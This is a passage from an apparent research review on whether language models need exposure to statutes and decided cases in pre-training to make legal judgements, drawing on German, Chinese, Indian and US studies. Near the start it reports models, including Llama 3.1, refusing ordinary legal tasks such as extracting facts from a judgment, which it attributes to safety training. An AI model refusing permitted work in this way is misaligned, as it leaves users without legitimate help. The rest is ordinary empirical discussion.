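| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

If a study puts such a sentence in its detailed prompt but not in its short one, refusals could hide any benefit from the statute. Refusals can't explain the GermEval results, where almost all the replies were usable. Kucherenko and colleagues suspect that safety training causes the refusals, since requests on these topics resemble those that models learn to refuse. They did not vary the training, and they say that a full explanation would require studying the training data and the models' internal workings.

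Safety training is a less convincing explanation for models that answer but find too many people guilty. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases that differ in one decisive condition, so the charge holds in only one case of each pair. They study pairs where a model declares the charge established in both cases. Using pairs that Qwen3-8B had judged correctly, they measured how the model's internal state differed between the two cases, then added that difference to its internal state while it judged a case it had got wrong. Depending on the legal ground, this could reverse 71% to 83% of the false guilty verdicts. It also weakened correct guilty verdicts, so making the model more lenient would not solve the problem.

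This bias more likely comes from court records than from safety training, which the researchers do not identify as the cause. Chinese courts almost never acquit, so the model may have learned the bias by seeing far more convictions than acquittals in training.

Korre and colleagues conclude the opposite, that their models were cautious about calling a tweet prosecutable. This can't be true of Llama 3 when it applied UK law without being given demonstrations or the text of the law. The tweets' average score was 0.68 and the model's mean error was 1.72, so its own scores must have averaged at least 1.04.

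### When the right answer is in dispute

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a legal expert to read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments. In one case, the models upheld a limit on commercial speech when they judged it "no more extensive than is necessary" and otherwise ruled against it. *Caveat Lector* (2024) had already pointed out that when a question allows several legal approaches, differing answers may all be viable.

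This accounts well for flips on cases that divided the judges, but not for a verdict that changes when "yes or no" becomes "no or yes". Models also do not simply reproduce human disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 questions about what is reasonable, and found that the models' answers were more uniform than the people's and leaned towards government and companies.

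A better test would check whether a model makes more of its errors on the items the experts disagreed about. Korre and colleagues' data would allow this test because three people scored every tweet under each law.

### Which causes more legal training could address

If a model answers out of habit, from what it learned in training, then training it on the right statutes and cases should improve its answers. But such a model would also keep applying the old version of a section after an amendment, whatever the prompt contained. The tests with falsified EU acts suggest that this habit is weaker than it seemed from the tests on section 130, at least where the supplied text is clear.

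A model might learn the limits of a vague term like "incites hatred" from decided cases, as lawyers do. This is another reason to include cases in pre-training, although the prompt could supply them as solved examples instead.

Refusals do not show that a model needs more exposure to law. Llama 3.1 refused to extract facts from a judgment, a task that requires no knowledge of legal norms, and training on more judgments probably would not have changed that. The fix is to change its safety training or leave out the sentence about the court. Disputed labels do not show a need for exposure either. A model trained on one group's labels can learn to predict that group's answers, but training on more law cannot make it agree with three experts who disagree with each other. A study that treats every refusal and every contested answer as ignorance of the law will therefore overstate the need for exposure.

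Most of the remaining case for exposure in training rests on how models handle vague terms, which a researcher could test by changing the prompt in two separate ways. One change would redefine incitement so that mere rejection of a group is enough, and the other would remove religious groups from the protected list. If a model's verdicts changed with the shorter list but not with the looser definition, the difficulty would lie in applying the standard. If they changed with both, the model could apply a standard it had probably never seen in training, and the case for exposure would be much weaker.

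## The argument that models must meet statutes and case types in pre-training

Some models cannot tell whether "incites hatred" fits a post even with the court's definition in the prompt. One explanation is that they met too few decided cases in training. Turned into an argument for the strong version of the thesis, this explanation needs four premises:

1. Models fail at legal judgement tasks because they lack legal knowledge, not because they misunderstand the task.
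2. A prompt cannot supply enough of that knowledge.
3. Pre-training on statutes and cases can supply it.
4. Later training, such as fine-tuning, cannot take its place.

The strong version of the argument fails if any of these premises is false, but the weak version, that exposure helps when the prompt stays the same, needs only the third.

### Who comes close to defending it

Developers of legal models make the claims closest to this argument. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, trained a family of Chinese legal models and concluded that legal competence is "a prerequisite for effective instruction alignment". Their evidence is that their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse than the official Qwen3 model of the same size when their model was fine-tuned without further legal pre-training. This evidence is weak because the official model had been through extensive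 later training by Qwen's developers, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models beat their official counterparts after the same fine-tuning.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PoliLegalLM* that continued pre-training integrates legal knowledge more deeply than fine-tuning on instructions alone. They add that a model with only this pre-training often struggles to apply what it has learned. Neither team claims that no prompt could make up for missing exposure. That stronger claim is better understood as an inference from failed prompts, such as the ones on section 130, than as a position anyone defends.

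Li and colleagues' own method is hard to reconcile with the second premise. They produced fine-tuning examples by having general models work through cases in stages, with statutes, lawyers' procedures and templates for legal argument in the prompt. They then had a model rewrite the reasoning as if it came from memory, and discarded examples that another model scored below 7 out of 10. If a prompt could not give a general model enough law to reason well, this process would mostly have produced bad examples.

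### Is legal knowledge what the models lack?

Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to separate models' legal knowledge from their understanding of the task. They gave five models the facts of 560 Chinese criminal cases, five for each of 112 charges, and asked for the charge. Some prompts included solved cases that a keyword search had picked for their similarity to the new one. Others always included the same two solved cases, both about common offences. These two cases show what an answer looks like but usually contain no law relevant to the new case, so they should help a model that has only misunderstood the question. Another prompt listed likely charges from the search results but included no solved cases. The table shows the models' accuracy.

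| Model | Question only | Two fixed cases | Two similar cases | List of likely charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 50.7% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.2% | 28.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 41.4% | 21.4% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 49.8% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 53.4% |

The fixed cases made almost no difference to two models and hurt the other three, while similar cases helped all five. Shui and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recalling legal knowledge, and that similar cases prompt the models to recall it.

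Part of the gain can be explained by the fact that similar cases often contain the right answer. The closest case in the search results had the right charge 48% of the time. A vote among the 17 closest cases, with no language model involved, was right 57.7% of the time, which was more accurate than GPT-4 given only the question. But the models did not simply copy the example, since ChatGPT still made mistakes when the researchers made sure the example always had the right charge.

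The list of charges is harder to fit into the argument, because it raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 points even though it contains only names and no law. A model that knew nothing about these offences could not have used their names so well, which suggests that ChatGPT had learned something about them in training but failed to produce it when asked an open question. But the list also narrows 112 possible answers to a few, which included the right one in 481 of the 560 cases, and it gives their official wording. The wording matters because the scoring program matched each answer to the charge with the most similar name, so a model that described the right offence in its own words could lose the point. Not knowing which answers are allowed is closer to misunderstanding the task than to not knowing the law.

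Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that the first premise is only partly true. In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turned 58 labelled legal datasets into about 12 million instructions with answers. They trained Flan-T5 XL, a general three-billion-parameter model, on various mixtures and tested it on the LegalBench tasks. A mixture of legal and general instructions raised its average score from 48.3 to 59.1. General instructions alone raised it to 56.0, so about 70% of the improvement required none of the added legal data. Legal instructions alone made the model worse. Much of the model's initial weakness was a lack of practice in following instructions of any kind.

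The results on tweets about insult support a similar conclusion, since some models improved greatly once their examples showed how rare punishable tweets were. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the failure on each task comes from missing legal knowledge. In charge prediction, missing or unrecalled legal knowledge seems to matter a good deal.

### How much a prompt can supply

GPT-4 reached 74.5% with four similar cases and the list of charges in the prompt, up from 55.2% with the question alone. The result that best supports the first premise therefore weakens the second, because the prompt supplied much of whatever was missing. The smaller models gained less, and some did worse as examples were added. BLOOMZ fell from 54.8% with one similar case to 26.6% with four and the list. Shui and colleagues traced this to similar-looking cases with different charges, which misled weak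 models more than strong ones.

The text of the law was much less useful than the solved cases. In another test, ChatGPT received the article defining a charge and had to say whether the defendant was guilty of it. It did this for the correct charge and for every charge the search had suggested. ChatGPT recognised 94.5% of the correct charges, but only 27.3% of its guilty verdicts were right. This implies about 3.5 guilty verdicts per case, while the records contain one.

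This looks like the failure that the second premise predicts, in which the model has the statute but still cannot distinguish one offence from another. The test's design probably exaggerates the failure. The same act can fit the wording of several articles, and lawyers then use further rules to decide which charge prevails, but ChatGPT was given one article at a time and could not compare them. The model also dates from early 2023.

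The premise is false for clear provisions. Most of the models that Molfetta and colleagues tested followed the falsified EU acts, whose invented dates and relations between laws cannot have been in the models' training data. Their general knowledge of EU legislation must have helped, but they needed no exposure to these particular provisions. If the premise holds at all, it holds only for open-textured terms.

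### What legal text adds to recall and to judgement

A fair test of the third premise changes the text a model reads in pre-training and keeps its size and fine-tuning the same. Chalkidis, Garneau and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA*. They continued the pre-training of RoBERTa, a general model, at two sizes (124 and 355 million parameters) on LeXFiles, a collection of about 19 billion tokens of legislation, court decisions and contracts from six legal systems. Comparing each resulting model, called LexLM, with the RoBERTa it started from shows what the extra training added, although the researchers also changed the vocabulary the model uses to split text.

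They measured two things. LegalLAMA tests recall by hiding a legal term or article number in a passage, as in "Article [blank] of the Convention", and having the model rank the possible answers. If the right answer comes first the model gets the full mark, if it comes second it gets half, and so on, so that

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the right answer to item $i$. (Chalkidis and colleagues average within each label first, so that rare answers count as much as common ones.) The other measure is performance on six classification tasks after fine-tuning. In one, the model reads the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which articles the applicant claimed the state had violated.

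| | RoBERTa base | LexLM base | RoBERTa large | LexLM large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, mean of eight tasks | 38.7 | 73.5 | 46.0 | 78.7 |
| Classification, mean macro-F1 of six tasks | 44.4 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| Human rights articles only, macro-F1 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 57.9 |

These are plain averages of the task scores. The published averages are lower because they match the harmonic mean, which a single low score can greatly reduce.

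Legal pre-training raised recall by more than 30 points at both model sizes, but classification scores rose by only 0.7 and 2.5 points. These results modestly support the weak version of the thesis. The strongest support comes from the human rights task, which most resembles legal judgement and improved by 6.4 points in the larger model. The argument for exposure usually assumes that a model which knows more law will judge better, and in this experiment that effect was small despite the large gain in recall.

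Even that gain depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Chalkidis and colleagues trained each model on the labelled data only once, to bring out what it had learned in pre-training. They note that the differences between general and legal models shrink after about five passes.

### How often a model has to meet a provision

A model learns a provision only weakly if it occurs once in a huge corpus. Section numbers are especially hard to learn from a single occurrence, because nothing about the number 130 suggests incitement and only repetition can connect the two. This may be why citing a nonexistent section worked as well for some models as citing the right one, and why GPT-4 could recite so little Chinese law in the *LawBench* tests.

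Pre-training can involve reading the same legal texts many times. One LegalLAMA task asks the model to fill in section numbers of the Canadian Criminal Code. Canadian legislation and court decisions make up about 67 million tokens of LeXFiles, or 0.35%, but the researchers raised their share of the training text to 3.7% so that American material would not dominate. Since the LexLM models read 256 billion tokens, they must have read the average Canadian document about 140 times.

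| Model | Score on Canadian section numbers |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 15.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 19.7 |
| PoL-BERT (mostly US law, large) | 19.9 |
| LexLM base | 50.6 |
| LexLM large | 68.8 |

The larger LexLM retained far more than the smaller one after the same number of repetitions, so the number needed to learn a section depends on the model's size. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might need far fewer.

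PoL-BERT's score suggests that just including a text in the training corpus can be almost useless. Its corpus, the Pile of Law, is a 256 GB collection of mostly American material that also contains the Canadian decisions used in LeXFiles, yet PoL-BERT scored about the same as a general model. But it also did badly on other recall tasks, so the scarcity of Canadian text may not be the only reason.

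If this carries over to larger models, exposure is a matter of degree. The argument for exposure is most plausible for rare case types, which may appear in only a handful of published decisions. A broad corpus is also least likely to teach these, so supporters of exposure would have to recommend repeating selected cases as well as collecting more legal text.

### Legal models that lose to general ones

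More law in training does not always produce a better legal model. PoL-BERT lost to the general RoBERTa of similar size on five of the six classification tasks. Another American model, CaseLawBERT, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021, learned only from US court decisions. Both were worse than RoBERTa at guessing hidden words in US court decisions, the very kind of text they had specialised in: 64% each, against 68% for the smaller RoBERTa and 73% for the larger. (The models divide words differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable.)

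Chalkidis and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the two models' training text. Quantity could also be an explanation, since RoBERTa had processed 2 trillion tokens by the end of its training, compared with 130 billion for PoL-BERT and 43 billion for CaseLawBERT. But variety seems to matter in its own right. LegalBERT, which was trained on European, British and American law, also processed only 43 billion tokens, yet it correctly predicted hidden words 79% of the time on average across the legal collections, better than either RoBERTa model.

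CaseLawBERT had one clear success. On CaseHOLD, where a model must pick which of five holdings fits a passage from a US judgment, it scored 77.6, against 72.7 for the RoBERTa of about its size and 75.6 for the larger one. On the European human rights cases, it scored only 29.1, against 40.5 for the smaller RoBERTa. Legal pre-training helped here where the test closely resembled the training text. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a model for one country's case law, but it does not suggest that training on judgments gives a model a general ability to apply legal norms.

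### Indian cases and foreign law

The strong version of the argument is that a model must be pre-trained on the relevant legislation, not just on any law. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant data. Legal experts selected 1,623 sets of facts from judgments of the Supreme Court of India and marked which of seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, from rioting to murder, applied to each. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on the same training cases. InLegalBERT had been pre-trained on Indian legal documents, LegalBERT on European, British and American ones, and the other three on general text.

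The published "Macro F1" scores do not equal the averages of the seven F1 scores beside them, and the highest is described in the text as an accuracy. The table below therefore uses plain averages of the F1 scores for the seven sections. It includes the two best prompted models for comparison.

| Model | Pre-training text | Use of labelled cases | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InLegalBERT | Indian law | Fine-tuning | .79 |
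| LegalBERT | European, British and US law | Fine-tuning | .76 |
| BERT | General | Fine-tuning | .62 |
| Longformer | General | Fine-tuning | .61 |
| RoBERTa | General | Fine-tuning | .61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | General | Examples in the prompt | .75 |
| GPT-4 | General | Examples in the prompt, with reasoning | .73 |

Pre-training on foreign legal text was associated with a gain of .14 over BERT, and pre-training on Indian legal text with only .03 more. If the pre-training text caused these differences, a model can get most of the benefit without any exposure to the relevant statute. The gain may have come from familiarity with how courts describe facts, or with offences such as murder and fraud that most legal systems share. India's code is also a product of British rule, so British law may have been unusually good preparation for it.

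The comparison supports the weak version better than the LexLM results do, but it has its own flaws. Part of the gap comes from criminal intimidation, an offence with only 116 training cases, where the general models scored between .02 and .10 and the legal models scored .37 and .45. Leaving it out narrows the gap between BERT and LegalBERT from .14 to about .11. The researchers also used a very low learning rate, which favours models that start closer to the task. And InLegalBERT may have been pre-trained on some of the test judgments, since the Supreme Court publishes them.

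DeepSeek scored .75 with a few examples and no fine-tuning, almost as good as the fine-tuned legal models and much better than the fine-tuned general ones. Because it is far larger and its training data probably included a lot of Indian law from the web, this result is little evidence of how a model would perform without that exposure. But it suggests that developers can get most of the benefit without specially selecting legal text.

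### Separating continued pre-training from later stages

The models discussed so far are tiny by current standards. Two studies tested continued pre-training on larger models by fine-tuning each model with and without it. Niklaus and colleagues used English legal text and four sizes of Flan-T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Li and colleagues, who call this stage mid-training, used Qwen3 and about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them from Chinese legal sources. LexEval is a broad Chinese legal benchmark, and JEC-QA consists of questions from China's legal qualification exam.

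| Starting model | Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Legal pre-training, then fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | LegalBench | 34.9 | 39.3 | +4.4 |
| Flan-T5 Base | LegalBench | 44.9 | 44.6 | −0.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | LegalBench | 58.1 | 55.9 | −2.2 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | LegalBench | 59.6 | 59.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | LexEval | 44.8 | 57.1 | +12.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | LexEval | 59.7 | 66.1 | +6.4 |
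| Qwen3 8B | LexEval | 63.7 | 68.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | JEC-QA | 26.3 | 39.8 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | JEC-QA | 46.0 | 53.8 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | JEC-QA | 52.6 | 56.4 | +3.8 |

In the American study, legal pre-training helped only the smallest model. In the Chinese study it helped all three models, but the largest gained about a third as much as the smallest. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that bigger models retain more law from their original pre-training and so have less to gain. If the trend continues, the benefit could be small for the leading models, which have far more than eight billion parameters. The results can't confirm this because they only cover models with up to 11 billion parameters.

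The Flan-T5 result is weaker evidence against legal pre-training than it looks. The extra training barely changed scores on LegalBench's rule tasks (the XL model scored 45.1 without it and 44.3 with it), so it may not have taught the models much law. Niklaus and colleagues mention several technical reasons, including a change of training objective between the two stages and a switch from short to long inputs. On the conclusion tasks, which require applying a rule to facts, the three larger models improved by 1.0 to 3.5 points, but scores vary so much between tasks that this could be noise.

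The XXL model's score nearly doubled after fine-tuning, from 31.3 to 59.6. But LegalBench's developers had reported 60.1 for the same model before any legal training, so the low starting score may reflect a problem with the test setup.

The Qwen3 gains, on the other hand, probably overstate what statutes and cases contributed. In the last part of the legal pre-training, Li and colleagues added all the examples they would later use for fine-tuning. They also included explanations and paraphrases that a much larger Qwen3 model had written from legal books and articles. The models were therefore trained on the later tasks and a stronger model's reasoning as well as on the law. The study had no third group of models trained on the same amount of other text to show how much the legal content mattered.

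The smallest model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 62.6 to 49.0 when legal pre-training came before fine-tuning, although the two larger models kept or improved theirs.

A similar comparison in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* found the largest gain. On questions about articles of law, human raters gave the model 84.0 out of 100 with continued pre-training and 44.0 without it. But the test had only 50 questions, and the full LuWen system also searches a legal database, which could explain much of the difference if the search was running during the test.

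### Whether later training can take its place

The premise that later training cannot replace pre-training has the least support of the four. Shui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small general model for Chinese, on about 100,000 labelled cases. It predicted the right charge in 89.6% of their test cases, 15 points more than GPT-4 with its best prompt. With 1,120 labelled cases it reached 68.0%, roughly level with ChatGPT. For this task, a large supply of labelled cases made up for BERT's lack of special legal pre-training. Shui and colleagues warn that such a model may rely on superficial features of the text, so a high score does not mean that it has learned what separates one offence from another.

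Some of the evidence cited for legal pre-training is really evidence for fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models are legal but they are not*, Jayakumar, Farooqui and Farooqui (2023) had three general models sort contract clauses into 100 types. The best, with 180 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 60.7, while LegalBERT, with 110 million, had 83.0. They took this to show the need for a powerful legal model. But LegalBERT had been fine-tuned on clauses from the same dataset, while the general models had only a prompt. When Chalkidis and colleagues fine-tuned LegalBERT and RoBERTa, a general model of similar size, for one pass over that dataset, LegalBERT scored 64.7 and RoBERTa 62.6. Legal pre-training may therefore account for very little of the 22-point gap.

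Later stages of training can also include the text of the law. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on five kinds of task, one of which was to write out a statutory provision given its name or number. The five tasks together raised the 8B model's exam score by 6.0 points, more than the 3.8 from continued pre-training. Huang and colleagues included 67,913 examples for memorising legal articles in their fine-tuning data. If a model only needs to meet a statute often enough, at whatever stage, then the fourth premise rests on a confusion between the content of training and its timing.

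Comparing legal models with general ones cannot settle the question either. Li and colleagues left earlier legal models out of their comparison because these lag well behind the leading general ones. Their own 8B model scored 71.2 on LexEval, just below GPT-5 (71.8) and Kimi K2 (72.8), general models that newer ones have since overtaken. This is impressive for its size, and a reason to train small models on extra legal text. But the general models were probably trained on a great deal of Chinese law too, perhaps more than the specialised one was. When a general model scores higher, the reason may be its size, its better data, its exposure to the law, or its exposure to the test questions, which for a national exam are widely available online.

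### An experiment that could decide the matter

Researchers could test this argument by inventing a norm and training two models on the same corpus, with the norm added for only one of them. Using a real norm would require removing every trace of it from the other model's training text, which is almost impossible. Deleting section 185 from a web corpus, for example, would also mean deleting the judgments, news reports, textbooks and forum posts that paraphrase it, and a few would slip through.

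Suppose they draft an offence of "degrading address" and write several hundred judgments on it. The invented courts consistently treat mockery of a person's work as degrading and mockery of their appearance as harmless. Nobody could guess this boundary from the statute, and most people's intuitions would point the other way. The researchers would then continue the pre-training of identical models on four versions of a corpus, all of the same length and general quality:

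- ordinary legal text with nothing about the offence;
- the same text with the statute added;
- the same text with the judgments added;
- the same text with both.

Each model would judge new cases under a series of prompts, from the section number alone to the full statute, a written definition of the boundary, and finally a large selection of the judgments. Write $s(e,p)$ for the score with training text $e$ and prompt $p$, and let $e = 0$ be the corpus without the offence. The value of exposure under a given prompt is then

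$$\Delta(e,p) = s(e,p) - s(0,p)$$

The weak version predicts that $\Delta$ is positive when both models get the same prompt. The strong version predicts that $s(0,p)$ stays below an adequate level for every prompt, even those containing the judgments. If $\Delta$ shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer, the prompt can replace exposure. Comparing a model trained on the statute-only corpus with one trained on the judgments-only corpus would show whether case types matter more than legislation.

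Three additions would make the results more useful. Including each judgment 1, 10 or 100 times in different runs would show how much exposure a model needs. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether the benefit fades as models grow, as it did for Qwen3. Fine-tuning the models pre-trained without the offence on the same judgments, with their outcomes as labels, would test directly whether later training can replace pre-training.

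The standard for "adequate" should come from lawyers, who could read the statute and the judgments and then label the new cases independently. Their agreement with each other would set the target. A model that came close to that target from the prompt alone would refute the strong version of the argument for this norm. If models of many sizes failed across many prompts, while models trained on the judgments succeeded, that would be the first direct evidence for the strong version.

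## Fine-tuning on labelled cases of the kind to be judged

Fine-tuning can expose a model to case types without another round of pre-training. In tests on German tweets, fine-tuned models beat the same models with optimised prompts every time, often by a wide margin. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned more law, because labelled cases also teach it things unrelated to law.

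### What a labelled case can teach

In each training step, the model reads a case and gives every possible answer a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. Over cases $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The labels usually come without reasons, so anything that helps to predict them lowers the loss.

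It helps a model to know where courts draw the line between harmless and punishable speech. If nearly all the training tweets that call a politician incompetent are labelled harmless, and most of those that mock someone's body are labelled punishable, the model can learn the difference even if nobody states it. This is legal knowledge as long as the labels match what a court would decide.

It also helps to know how common each outcome is. A model combines the evidence in a tweet with the starting odds that any tweet is punishable:

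$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{strength of the evidence} \times \text{odds before reading}$$

Suppose the wording of a tweet is three times as likely in a punishable tweet as in a harmless one. If half of all tweets were punishable, this one would have a 75% chance of being punishable. In the GermEval data, which has 415 punishable tweets and 2,848 harmless ones, the chance is only 30%. The more likely answer changes from punishable to harmless, even though the model's interpretation of the tweet and the law is the same.

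Finally, the model learns the answer format. A scoring program may count a correct judgement as wrong if the model writes a paragraph where the program expects one word. A few examples are often enough to teach the format.

Most studies report a single gain that mixes all three effects, but there are ways to estimate how much of it is legal knowledge.

### Five models before and after fine-tuning

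Steigerwald and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on all four tasks of the GermEval 2026 contest. One task is to detect defamation under sections 185 to 187. The other three are to classify whether a tweet calls on its readers to do something (legal or not), how it treats the democratic order, and what part violence plays in it. The models were Ministral (8 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), two versions of the German-language model LLäMmlein (7 billion), and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion).

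The baseline for each model was an optimised prompt. The Mistral model wrote candidate prompts, each model tried them on 10 to 20 training tweets per class, and the highest-scoring prompts became the starting point for the next round.

Steigerwald and colleagues then fine-tuned each model twice, once to write the label after reading short definitions of the classes and once with a classification head. With the head, the loss for each tweet was

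$$-w_y\,(1-p)^2 \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and the weight $w_y$ is higher for rarer classes. A tweet that the model already gets right with 90% confidence keeps only 1% of its ordinary loss, while one at 50% keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the difficult tweets. With weights based on the original class counts, a punishable tweet would count about seven times as much as a harmless one.

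The table shows macro-F1 scores on defamation, in percent. Each model was trained five times, each time with a different fifth of the tweets held out for testing, and the score is the average of the best three runs.

| Model | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuned to write the label | Fine-tuned with a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLäMmlein 7B, chat version | 41.7 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| LLäMmlein 7B, base version | 46.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
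| Ministral 8B | 52.3 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 67.8 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 71.1 | 83.8 | 81.1 |

Fine-tuning also gave the best results for every model on the other three tasks. The next table shows the results for the 128B model, using the better of its two fine-tuned versions.

| Task | Tweets in the largest class | Tweets in the other classes | Optimised prompt | Fine-tuned | Gain |
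|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 14,405 | 1,434 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 7 |
| Democratic order | 13,818 | 1,839, 143 and 53 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 36 |
| Violence | 15,901 | 197, 130, 102, 74 and 27 | 36.0 | 59.2 | 23 |
| Defamation | 2,848 | 415 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 13 |

Counting only the best three of five runs slightly overstates the gain from fine-tuning. With all five, the 128B model's gain on defamation falls from 12.7 to 12.1 points. Some runs did very poorly. On the democratic order task, one run of the 128B model with a head scored 24.1, well below the result from prompting.

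The baseline has a larger weakness, because the optimiser chose prompts on equal numbers of tweets from each class. A prompt might lead a model to catch 90% of punishable tweets and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. In a balanced sample, 82% of the flagged tweets would be punishable, so the prompt would look good, but in the real data only about 40% would be. The optimisation therefore did little to favour prompts that made a model more selective. In tests by Gnadt and colleagues on the same defamation data, a carefully chosen set of eight demonstrations raised Gemma-4 26B's score to 75.4, which would reduce the gap to fine-tuning from 13 points to about eight.

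For the two LLäMmlein models, much of the gain probably came from learning to do the task at all. With prompting alone, they scored no better than a program that always answers "not punishable" (about 47). The base version was not trained to follow instructions, so its gain of 35 points is weak evidence of how much law it learned.

Learning how rare punishable tweets are probably explains less of the gain from fine-tuning than one might expect. The weights in the classification head largely cancel the advantage of common labels, yet on defamation the models with these weights did about as well as those without them. If fine-tuning had mainly taught the models that punishable tweets are rare, the models with the weights should have done worse. This evidence is indirect, and a better test would use the training tweets to choose the probability above which each prompted model flags a tweet as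 punishable. Any remaining gap between the prompted and fine-tuned models would have to come from something other than knowing how common the offence is.

Fine-tuning on about 3,000 labelled tweets raised the five models' defamation scores from between 42 and 71 when prompted to between 81 and 84, and nearly eliminated the differences due to size and pre-training. This is evidence against the claim that later training can't make up for what a model missed in pre-training, although the pre-training data for all five models probably included section 185.

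For the contest, nine fine-tuned models voted on each tweet. The winning system used only LLäMmlein and Phi-4 and scored 83.02 on the 577 hidden defamation tweets. Another version, in which the 128B model supplied six of the nine votes, scored 80.58. This difference is not good evidence that the smaller models were better, because catching four more punishable tweets would raise the score by about two points if such tweets were as common in the hidden set as in the training data. The winning score does show that a developer can get this result without a very large model.

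### When the labels depart from the definition

The 36-point gain on the democratic order task may be the weakest evidence about law, even though it looks like the strongest evidence for fine-tuning. The models had to sort tweets into harmless posts, legitimate criticism of the government, agitation and calls for its overthrow. Ludwig and Altmann (2025) tested prompts on an earlier edition of this task in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*. Ludwig also led the tests on section 130.

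With only the class definitions in the prompt, the best of three open models had a macro-F1 of .41. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the best score to .56, and adding solved examples raised it to .57. Splitting the task into separate questions helped less (.49). All of these scores were below the contest winner's .71.

These scores come from different data. Ludwig and Altmann used a development set with 50 tweets from each class, while the winner's score is from the contest's test set. A balanced set usually gives higher scores on this measure, because it has proportionally fewer harmless tweets that can be mistaken for the rare classes. The true gap was therefore probably larger than .14. Phi-4 scored .53 with its best prompt on the balanced tweets, but .35 with the optimised prompt when Steigerwald and colleagues tested it on the 2026 data in their natural proportions.

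Ludwig and Altmann also read the tweets that every model had misclassified with every prompt. By definition, a subversive tweet calls for the violent removal of the government, but nearly two thirds of the missed ones called for the chancellor or the governing party to leave office without calling for force. One urged readers to get their family and friends to vote nationalist. Half of the harmless tweets that the models got wrong called for violence, but not clearly against the state.

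The models' answers on the subversive tweets seem to follow the written definition more closely than the labels do. The annotators may have read more into these slogans because they knew the network, or they may have made mistakes. Either way, a fine-tuned model can learn that such slogans usually get the "subversive" label, which it could not learn from studying the law. Each class had only 50 tweets, so these are few cases, but they show how training on labels can raise a model's score while moving it away from the stated rule.

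The defamation labels follow a scheme that lawyers designed, so the gain there is better evidence about law, despite the conventions in that scheme.

### Earlier comparisons on American law

In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) had already found that a small fine-tuned model could beat a much larger prompted one. They fine-tuned an open model on legal annotation tasks, which involve reading a legal text and recording a particular fact or category. It averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 62% for GPT-4. They also found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally fell short of what legal work requires. Both models are now outdated, but the GermEval results suggest that fine-tuning still has an advantage on at least some tasks.

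Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, tested whether instructions that work for people also work for models. The task was to classify paragraphs by how the US Supreme Court interprets statutes in them. "Formal" reasoning treats the law as a closed system of rules, while "grand" reasoning also considers a decision's social, political and economic consequences. Paragraphs with neither form a third class. The concepts are about as hard to apply as those in legal judgement, although the task doesn't involve applying a norm to facts.

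Four senior law students spent a semester labelling paragraphs and revising their instructions. Agreement among the students improved when they added a decision chart but remained moderate (.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Thalken and colleagues then prompted GPT-4 with the same definitions, examples or decision steps. They also fine-tuned several much smaller models on three quarters of the 2,748 paragraphs.

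The best fine-tuned model, LEGAL-BERT, had a macro-F1 of .70. The published figures for GPT-4 are .22 with the definitions, .45 with the examples and .34 with the steps. Macro-F1 should equal the plain average of the scores on the three classes, but for GPT-4 those averages are .46, .48 and .49. The advantage of fine-tuning is therefore closer to .2 than to the .48 that Thalken and colleagues report for the definitions.

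Legal pre-training made little difference here. BERT, a general model of the same kind, scored .68 after the same fine-tuning, so most of the performance came from training on the labelled paragraphs. The models may have relied partly on vocabulary. To get enough relevant paragraphs, Thalken and colleagues drew about a quarter of the sample from paragraphs with terms such as "dictionary" or "plain meaning", and another quarter from those with terms such as "legislative history". A model could do fairly well by linking these terms to the two styles.

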